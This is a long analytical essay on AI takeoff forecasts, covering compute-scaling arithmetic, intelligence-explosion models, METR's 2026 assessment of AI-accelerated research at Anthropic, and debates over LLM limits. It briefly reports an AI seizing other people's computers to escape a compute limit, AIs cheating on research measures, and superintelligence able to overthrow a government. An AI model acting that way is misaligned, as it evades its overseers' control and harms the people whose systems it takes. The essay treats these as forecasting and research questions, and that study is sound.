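Between hours 15 and 40, AlphaGo Zero gained about 1.9 standard deviations with slightly less than three times the compute. At that rate, ten times the compute would add about 4 standard deviations. But progress within one training run can be misleadingly fast, partly because the network may be the wrong size for the amount of training. DeepMind's final version used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to reach the same ratings. Greenblatt therefore estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute.

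If each tenfold increase in compute brings a gain of 4, a gain of 5.5 takes 10 to the power of 5.5/4, or about 24 times the compute. If each tenfold increase brings a gain of only 2, it takes about 560 times. Greenblatt gives a narrower range of 30 to 300 times.

For AI in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, gaining 5.5 would take about 38,000 times the compute (10^(5.5/1.2)). He bases this partly on exams that both people and AIs have taken. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests, and each step probably involved about ten times more reinforcement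 learning.

Redwood Research warns that the 1.2 figure has "huge error bars". The figure also covers the number of AI copies and their speed, as well as their skill. Greenblatt assumes that each tenfold increase would allow three times as many copies of the AI and make each one 1.25 times as fast. Over a 38,000-fold increase, developers would get about 150 times as many copies, each nearly three times as fast. The Go figure counts only skill, so the two rates are closer than they look.

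The table applies both rates to Byrnes's and Greenblatt's starting points. It treats Byrnes's adult-level AGI as a skilled person. Greenblatt's inefficient early version already matches top experts and has only 3 standard deviations left to gain.

| First version | Left to gain | Total FLOP at Go's rate | Total FLOP at 1.2 per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: 2 × 10²² FLOP | 5.5 | 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
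| Greenblatt: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 | 2 × 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁸ |

If Byrnes is right about the starting point and Go's rate applies, a strongly superhuman AI would take less compute to train than GPT-4 did. Even at the slower rate, it would take about 1.5 times as much as Grok 4 did. From Greenblatt's starting point, it would take roughly 3 to 190 times as much as Grok 4 did, so developers would probably need much better algorithms, many more chips, or both.

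The arithmetic is less favorable to a small team working in a basement. Ten H100s would need 58 days for Byrnes's first training run. To finish a run 30 to 300 times as large in the same time, a team would need 300 to 3,000 H100s, and at the slower rate it would need 380,000. A small team could avoid needing so many chips by improving its algorithm, or by running many fast copies of its system instead of making the system more skilled. Byrnes's idea of superintelligence includes speed, numbers and skill, so a million fast copies of a brilliant scientist might qualify even if none were far more brilliant than the best human.

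Greenblatt also allows that a new paradigm might gain much more from each increase in compute. He guesses that making a human brain ten times as large would add about 4 standard deviations of IQ, once the brain had adapted to its size. If AGI gained 4 to 6 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in compute, it could go from skilled to strongly superhuman with 8 to 24 times the compute, probably within months and perhaps within weeks. He considers this plausible but unlikely.

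### The premise that divides them

Byrnes and Greenblatt agree that an AI can far exceed human ability, and that researchers will build weaker versions first. They disagree about what the new paradigm will be like when it first surpasses LLMs at something important. Byrnes expects it to be nearly complete and already cheap to train. In that case, developers could reach superintelligence mostly by making the system larger and faster and copying it, and 30 person-years of work might be enough. Greenblatt expects it to be partial and expensive, with years of improvement ahead. Large companies would then use the early versions during those years, much as Christiano predicted.

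The history of AI mostly favours Greenblatt. LLMs were useful long before they were efficient, and researchers got good results in Go and chess before they found the best method. Byrnes can point to AlphaGo Zero, which quickly passed human level as it trained, but it came after weaker programs. To expect a different pattern this time, he has to rely on his view that the brain's algorithm is simple and does little until its essential parts are in place.

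In June 2025 Greenblatt put the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of progress at 10 percent before AIs can fully automate AI research, and at 20 percent before extreme superintelligence. Two years of progress is perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective compute. If each tenfold gain adds 1.2 standard deviations of ability, this would add about 3, enough to take an AI from skilled to slightly better than the best human, but not to strongly superhuman.

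Greenblatt gave only about a 3 percent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. This scenario is much narrower than Byrnes's forecast, which could still prove right if the team took 18 months or used 100 H100s.

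## Whether AI research by AI would speed up the takeoff

If Greenblatt is right, a new paradigm will need years of improvement after it first becomes useful. The takeoff could still be fast if AIs did most of that work, as Good and Yudkowsky imagined. Economists have since modeled this idea mathematically, and in 2026 METR tried to measure the effect inside a leading AI company.

### Effort and difficulty

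In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the rate at which an AI's intelligence improves as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that people or the AI itself put into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Neither quantity has a unit, so the formula alone can't be used to make a forecast.

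In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes restates his difference from *AI 2027* in terms of optimisation power and recalcitrance. Takeoff is sharp in *AI 2027* because optimisation power rises even faster than recalcitrance, whereas Byrnes expects low recalcitrance to make it sharp without any growth in optimisation power.

Suppose 15 people were halfway through Byrnes's 30 person-years of work when AIs took over and worked ten times as fast. The remaining work would take about five weeks instead of a year, but the takeoff would have been short even without the AIs' help. By contrast, just one million of the person-years in *AI 2027* would take 5,000 researchers 200 years, so AIs would have to multiply the research effort a hundredfold to finish in two years.

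In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI gains by spending some of its thinking on making itself better at thinking. Progress accelerates if each improvement lets the AI make the next one in less time, but dwindles if improvements get harder so quickly that even the improved AI takes longer over each one.

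He took human evolution as evidence that returns don't fall steeply, since our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years without any sign that each gain required enormously more selection pressure. By Byrnes's account, he also considered human institutions even less efficient than human brains, which would leave AI plenty of room to outdo people at AI research. These arguments don't quantify the return.

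### The standard model

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has tried to find that number. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen if AIs took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same.

In their toy example, one AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AGIs. The pair will need three months for the next doubling if it takes six papers, but only a month and a half if it takes three. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

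The general version uses r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the research ever done on the problem) doubles. One doubling of efficiency then needs 1/r doublings of cumulative input, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/r). The research needed for each successive doubling of efficiency grows by the same factor. But the number of AI researchers also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

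With r = 2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the second takes about three weeks, the third takes two weeks, and the first ten (a thousandfold gain) take 3.3 months in total. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first four take 15 months and the first ten take 85 years. With r = 1, every doubling takes a month.

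For any r above 1, the formula implies infinite progress in a finite time. This can't happen, because there is a limit to how good an algorithm a given set of chips can run, and r must fall towards zero as researchers approach that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be just above human level.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1, if it starts fast enough. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and software takes one month to double the first time, it would become about 30 times better in a little under a year, roughly the pace they estimated for AI as a whole in 2025. If r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes only three days, the first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 pace, and the second year only one and a half.

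### Estimates of r

Human researchers already improve software, so one can estimate r before research is automated, by comparing the growth of their efforts with the growth of software efficiency. Eth and Davidson rely largely on estimates that Epoch AI made in this way. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to these estimates.

| Field | Epoch AI's central estimate of r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
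|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. Its estimates of r range from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with either acceleration or a slowdown. They then raise the estimate, perhaps by a factor of two for improvements made after a model's initial training and by another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Their resulting best guess for AI software is about 1 to 4. Both adjustments are judgements, and without them the case for r above 1 is much weaker.

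The measurements have other problems. Epoch AI estimated research effort in image recognition by counting authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, which doesn't account for how good the researchers were or how many worked at companies without publishing. The chess, logic and linear programming figures mostly concern methods that don't use neural networks. The reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data, not computing power. Even the image recognition figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, while the toy model depends on the computing power needed to run one, although Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI found similar rates of improvement for both.

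The most serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the period. If researchers found better algorithms partly because they could run more and larger experiments every year, the formula overstates how much their thinking contributed. Automated researchers working on a fixed set of chips would then make less progress than r implies.

A later paper from Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses ranges for the inputs. It assumes an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times and a 60 percent chance that progress then accelerates. Under these assumptions, AI would have about a 60 percent chance of making at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of making at least ten. The paper draws heavily on the same 2024 estimates as Eth and Davidson's, so it is not independent support for theirs. *The software intelligence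 explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds suggestive evidence that r is above 1, but argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified.

The standard model also assumes that AIs do all the research. Tadepalli models a more gradual handover, in which better AI supplies more research from the same chips and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, the ones left to people can slow all the research, but people can also move to those tasks. Eth and Davidson note that if AIs handled 95 percent of the work, researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5 percent, so much of the acceleration could come before full automation.

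### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. A million brilliant researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The usual one here, giving equal weight to computing power K and research labour L, is

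research output = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p)

The substitution parameter p measures how well one input can replace the other. When p is negative, the inputs complement each other, and a shortage of either limits the result. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, Lᵖ approaches zero and the speed of research approaches (½)^(1/p). If p is −1, research can never go more than twice as fast as it did at the start, however many AIs work on it. If p is −0.2, the limit is (½)^(−5), or 32 times the starting speed.

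| Substitution parameter | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |

A twofold ceiling on research speed would rule out an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. A 32-fold ceiling would allow a decade's worth of research in under four months, although reaching it would require an enormous number of AIs. In either case, the acceleration would eventually stop. Once research reaches its maximum speed, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last because it requires more research.

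Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour replaces compute from the mix of the two that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee, but if it needs the two in fixed proportions, the price should hardly affect the mix.

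Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute. There is a ceiling only when the elasticity is below 1, which corresponds to a negative p. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, which counted runs near the size of the best current model instead of raw computing power. Researchers may need runs that large because experiments on small models may be a poor guide to large ones, and these runs became more expensive every year as models grew. The elasticity in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

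So the same data support either no bottleneck or an almost total one, and Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The staff counts also include people who did no research.

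Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AIs could also remove bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But small experiments can mislead, as they did with Kaplan's mistaken rule for scaling. Another source of delay is training, which could take months for each new generation of AI.

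*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that data and the chips needed to run the AI researchers could also become scarce. If the AIs can write programs but can't obtain the data that a new model needs, running more of them won't help much.

### What happens if progress depends on scale

The earlier finding that most gains in training efficiency grew with scale is relevant here. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the gain from better algorithms between 2017 and 2025 at about 21,400-fold if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold for a developer that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. For that developer, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to transformers.

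That correction could decide whether progress accelerates. It lowers the gain from 21,400-fold, or about 14.4 doublings, to 155-fold, or about 7.3. If r were 1.4 with growing compute, reducing it in the same proportion would give about 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. This is only an illustration, because the 1.4 comes from image recognition and the correction from language models. It also leaves out reasoning training, and nobody has properly measured how that depends on scale.

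Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worthwhile, past progress is weak evidence of how many are waiting at the next level. Automated researchers who started work when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might find many improvements that were useless at 10²⁷. Even with their computing power fixed, they would be working at a level that no human researcher had explored.

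### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence. From August to October, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal test scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

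The figure is uncertain. METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index of test scores. According to Lorica, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work.

Readers also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic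 also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures that came with reasoning models. That acceleration can't by itself explain the new one, because METR's comparison period includes the first year of those models. A later improvement in training methods might explain some of the new acceleration.

Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

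In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out in three steps how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast given the uncertainty.
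2. Finding algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and p is 0, output grows with the square root of labour, so the effective amount of labour must have grown 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, for a total of maybe 10 times.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes in the outside world. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to the tenfold figure, though people may judge their own productivity poorly.

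Her first step is also a rough test of the compute bottleneck. If p were −1, no amount of AI labour could have more than doubled the speed of research, so algorithmic progress could not have tripled without more experiments. If p were −0.2, tripling it would take about 12 times the labour, close to what the staff reported. But if the true overall speed-up is 1.4, algorithms need only have improved about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is possible even if p is −1. Anthropic may also have had more compute for experiments. METR's result is therefore some evidence against the most severe bottleneck, but it can't show how far the acceleration will go.

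### Erdil's forecast and the replies

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is doubtful about such a speed-up. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded a discussion on 27 November between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil describes a feedback loop in which AIs use a fixed pool of compute and real-world data far more efficiently, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability, and puts it at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

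Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AIs will take over the whole research process in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects the automated researchers to solve the weaknesses of present AIs, such as their need for huge amounts of data, and says these weaknesses will "melt away relatively quickly". If he is right, LLM research could itself produce the efficient learner that Byrnes expects from a different paradigm.

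Erdil's estimate is less sceptical than it sounds. Forethought's model gives about a 20 percent chance of ten years of progress happening in one, assuming that AIs already do all the research. Erdil's 10 to 20 percent also accounts for the possibility that they won't be doing so by 2029. Erdil has also studied the evidence himself. A 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu cite, found it possible, on mixed evidence, that returns to research are high enough for an explosion.

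Christiano now expects more from the feedback loop than Erdil does, although he had argued for years that takeoff would probably be gradual. In an interview earlier that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year. He expects this AI to come from the large companies rather than a basement.

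In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also argues that AIs that were still poor at most jobs could become excellent at AI research, then produce successors that were good at everything. His reason is that AIs improve fastest where a computer can score their work, and AI research offers many such scores, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in choosing a measure that AIs can't satisfy by cheating. Patel answered that real advances show up on many measures at once, as when the transformer, designed for translation, also worked for images. Using many measures makes cheating easier to detect, but METR's evidence comes mainly from the well-specified tasks where his argument is strongest.

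### Whether this applies to a method that needs little compute

All these estimates describe research on LLMs or older software. A new learning algorithm would have its own value of r, which nobody can measure before the algorithm exists. Byrnes in effect expects this r to be very high at first, because improvements would be easy to find. He could be right even if r for LLMs is below 1.

The compute bottleneck, by contrast, depends on who has the algorithm. If each AGI needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the ten H100s in Byrnes's scenario could run 40 of them at human speed. Working day and night, they would supply about as many hours as 170 full-time employees and could do 30 person-years of work in roughly two months, which would greatly speed up a small team.

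But the AGIs would need the same ten chips for their experiments. One full training run would occupy all ten for 58 days, during which no AGI could do any research. The team could manage about six runs a year, however clever its AIs became. The team could escape this limit by renting more chips, or its AI could take over other people's computers, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2008, but either way the system would no longer be confined to the basement.

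The bottleneck would barely slow a large company that learned the method. A third of the compute that went into Grok 4 would be enough for about 8,000 full training runs of Byrnes's size. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of experiments near the size of the best model limits research. If training needed little compute, a large company could run a huge number of these experiments, and the pessimistic estimate would be much less convincing. Recursive self-improvement is therefore likely to favour whoever has the most chips, even if the algorithm needs very few.

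LLMs might also speed up the search for the new algorithm. Byrnes expects them to help only as PyTorch (a standard library for programming neural networks) and Google have helped, and not as independent researchers. If METR is right about Anthropic, LLMs already do more than that for research on LLMs. It is less clear whether they would be as useful in finding a different paradigm. An LLM developer can change one detail, train a model and see whether the score rises. According to Byrnes, a brain-like learner does nothing impressive until its essential parts are in place, so an AI searching for one might try thousands of variations and see almost no change in the score until the learner was nearly finished.

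## Whether large language models get there first

The scenario's fourth claim is that LLMs will not reach superintelligence before somebody finds a better paradigm. Byrnes did not defend this claim in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he wrote that people would probably learn the answer quite soon. He has since given his reasons, mostly in a July 2026 essay and his replies to comments on it. LLMs have kept improving quickly in the meantime.

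### Imitation as the main source of ability

Byrnes accepts that RLVR, which is training on problems whose answers a computer can check, matters a lot in practice. But he thinks the imitation of text matters far more, and compares RLVR to an elephant and imitation to Mount Everest.

His main argument is about information. A model that trains on 10,000 tokens of human text can learn something from every token. A model that writes a 10,000-token attempt at a problem, and finds out only whether the answer was right, receives at most one bit. Byrnes estimates that even if RLVR took up half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information. (His guess for its actual share of compute is about 20 percent.)

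A commenter asked why companies would spend a fifth of their compute on RLVR if it is so inefficient. Byrnes answered that RLVR changes the model only a little, but companies value that change and can't get it more efficiently. They can imitate another model that already reasons well, but somebody has to train that model first. Another commenter added that imitation now yields little improvement, since ten times the compute removes only about 11 percent of the remaining avoidable error.

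Byrnes had claimed that an hour of computing spent on RLVR adds far less ability. After this exchange he reworded the claim to say that it conveys far less information. The two differ because much of what a model learns from text, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, has little to do with how well it reasons. A few bits that improve its general reasoning could be far more useful.

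If LLMs get most of their ability from imitation, they should be good mainly where people have already produced ideas and examples to copy. RLVR should help mainly where a computer can check the answers. Byrnes thinks LLMs do best where both conditions hold, as in debugging. He has seen no demonstration that checkable rewards alone can take an LLM far beyond anything people have thought of. Whether LLMs have a ceiling therefore depends largely on whether RLVR can create abilities that don't come from imitation.

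### Whether RLVR creates new abilities

In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. If a model could solve a problem after RLVR, it generally could before too, given up to 1,000 or so attempts. This suggests that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities reliable. Two other papers reported comparable performance from models without RLVR. One used a cleverer way of repeatedly sampling the model's output, and the other used random changes to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and a majority vote among the resulting versions.

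ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reports the opposite. After prolonged reinforcement learning, a small model solved some tasks every time, while the original version failed no matter how many attempts it made. Byrnes points out that the paper's graphs stop at 256 attempts, and he doubts that the result shows a new ability.

Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the original model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. It will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, so nobody will see it succeed. If RLVR raises the success rate on those same steps to 95 percent, without teaching the model any new ones, the model will solve the whole problem 36 percent of the time.

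The example explains ProRL's result, but it also suggests that the distinction may not matter much. A model that improves from one success in 10²⁰ attempts to more than one in three has, in practice, gained the ability to solve the problem.

Byrnes also compares the two kinds of training in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success. In his made-up case, imitation raises the chance from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1 percent, which takes 322 bits, and RLVR raises it from 0.1 to 90 percent, which takes only 10. RLVR would contribute about 65 bits in the 20-step example. Byrnes answers that a model with no training at all would have an even smaller chance on such a long task, so imitation would still have contributed more.

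Another paper, whose authors include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, examined what happens inside the models. It concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has, such as backtracking or re-examining an assumption, while training it to imitate worked solutions adds new ones. Byrnes warns that all these studies used older or openly available models, and that the leading companies may have better methods.

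AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can create abilities from scratch. In principle RLVR could do the same for mathematics, but an untrained LLM would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Companies can get around part of this problem. One commenter on Byrnes's essay described a method in which a person gives the model hints until it solves a problem, and the model then trains on its solution with the hints removed, so that it learns to solve such problems without help. The commenter thought that such methods could easily make this stage of training contribute more than ten times as much as plain reinforcement learning.

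Byrnes also cites the notes LLMs write while reasoning as evidence that RLVR has not changed the models very much. RLVR generally rewards only the final answer, so he would expect it to push the notes towards an unreadable private code, but they are still mostly readable. A commenter objected that human experts also write clearly about ideas they formed without words. Byrnes accepts that a model can have some new ideas and still write readable notes, but he thinks a complete transformation would show in the notes. He compares a teenager in her first number theory class with the mathematician she later becomes, whose notes would mean nothing to her younger self.

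### Learning that lasts

Byrnes's third reason is that LLMs can't keep learning as people do and can't acquire that ability through imitation. An LLM's weights stay fixed while it is in use, and it can only add notes to its context window.

Some researchers have trained networks on records of another system's gradual improvement, hoping the network would learn how to improve. Byrnes read three of their papers and thinks the idea doesn't really work. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, updating actual weights at each step. A system that did this would be running the algorithm rather than imitating it.

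He also doubts that long notes can replace changes to the weights. He thinks an LLM can use a set of ideas fluently only if nearly all of them appeared repeatedly in its training, and that it would fail if its context window contained many new, interrelated concepts. He expects that a population of human geniuses would found new sciences in the equivalent of 100 years, but that LLMs sealed in a data centre for that long would not.

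An obvious way to let a language model keep learning is to keep changing its weights after release. A reader of one of Scott Alexander's essays pointed out that the weights already change throughout reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and that companies freeze them only before release. Another reader thought the obstacle was mostly economic, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model and would have to start again when the next model came out. A company that trains a new model every few months already has a slow and costly form of continual learning, though its staff decide what each model learns.

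Byrnes accepts that an LLM that kept training on its own discoveries would be a real continual learner, but he doesn't believe that LLMs could put useful new concepts into their own weights this way. One commenter offered a counterexample, a new system that improved by proving theorems. Byrnes replied that it relied on the proof-checking language Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed. He then left the argument, saying that time would tell.

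### How far LLMs had come by late 2026

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and find that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

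Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to growing tenfold a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* noted the same pace and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow faster than total spending only while it is a small share of the total. The pace had not slowed by November, which is some evidence against a nearby limit, though the forecast covers another year.

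The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But people differ in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that difference would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

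Forecasts made during the year were both too low and too high. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. A model released in February reached about 12 hours, and in March Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure is close to her first forecast, but the comparison isn't exact because METR had made the tasks harder.

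LLMs are weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues, however, find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Byrnes would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if LLMs were simply learning the checkable skills first.

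### What the mathematical results show

Mathematics has a large human literature and answers that a computer can check, so Byrnes would expect LLMs to do well at it. Even so, progress in 2026 was unusually fast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025.

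Many of the year's results came from OpenAI, which released 372 of them on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model 4,000 major problems, so it made progress on about 9 percent. Of the 372 results, 63 percent are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21 percent are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to a rule.

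Byrnes thinks such results add little to the stock of human ideas. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of accumulated chess and Go knowledge in training runs of up to 72 hours, without copying any of it. LLMs instead absorb what mathematicians have built, and RLVR then adjusts it slightly. He says a mathematician who reads an LLM's proof learns something new much as one learns a stranger's name, because anyone with the right background can follow the proof using ideas they already have. He was thinking mainly of an earlier result, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

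Some mathematicians' reactions to the October release fit this reading. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that two of the solutions rely on a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. But he also calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says the two problems could not be farther apart. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them.

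A commenter objected to Byrnes that human discoveries, too, are mostly familiar ideas rearranged around a small new insight. Byrnes replied that this is true only of small steps. Over some 200 years, mathematicians took number theory from nothing to the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking it to other fields. The results of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mostly answer questions people had already asked. They refute the idea that LLMs can only repeat what they have read, but they don't yet show an LLM building a new field and then relying on it.

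### Whether progress has been smooth

LLM scores on Epoch AI's combined index, a broad measure of ability, show no sign of the levelling off that would be expected if LLMs were close to a ceiling. In November 2026 Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals about four months of progress at the recent pace of about 15 points a year. The recent pace is faster than the earlier trend, but far short of the jump Byrnes expects from a new paradigm.

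Some apparent jumps come from the timing of releases. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models can suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Anthropic's internal models rule this out and show a more general acceleration. A jump that surprises the public may therefore be less abrupt inside the company.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that anyone can answer the question from scores. No measure of AI ability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, so a steady rise in the index could hide a leap in what models can do or make a small improvement look like a leap.

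### Byrnes's own test

Byrnes's test for AGI is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. METR's results are still far from this. A founder who works 2,000 hours a year for ten years puts in 20,000 hours, about 740 times METR's 27-hour horizon. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 20,000 hours in just under three years. If the company also had 1,000 employees throughout, the total would be about 20 million hours, and the horizon would take about six years to reach it.

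Cotra suggests it might take less time because most large projects are made up of shorter tasks rather than one long one. Once AIs can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide the work among the rest. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from an unwritten sense of the whole. Dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

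Both arguments are about the length of the work, but length may not be the main obstacle. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Someone who runs a company has to decide what to sell and whom to trust, and may not find out for years whether the decisions were right. Such decisions are closer to the judgement tasks on which LLMs still do badly.

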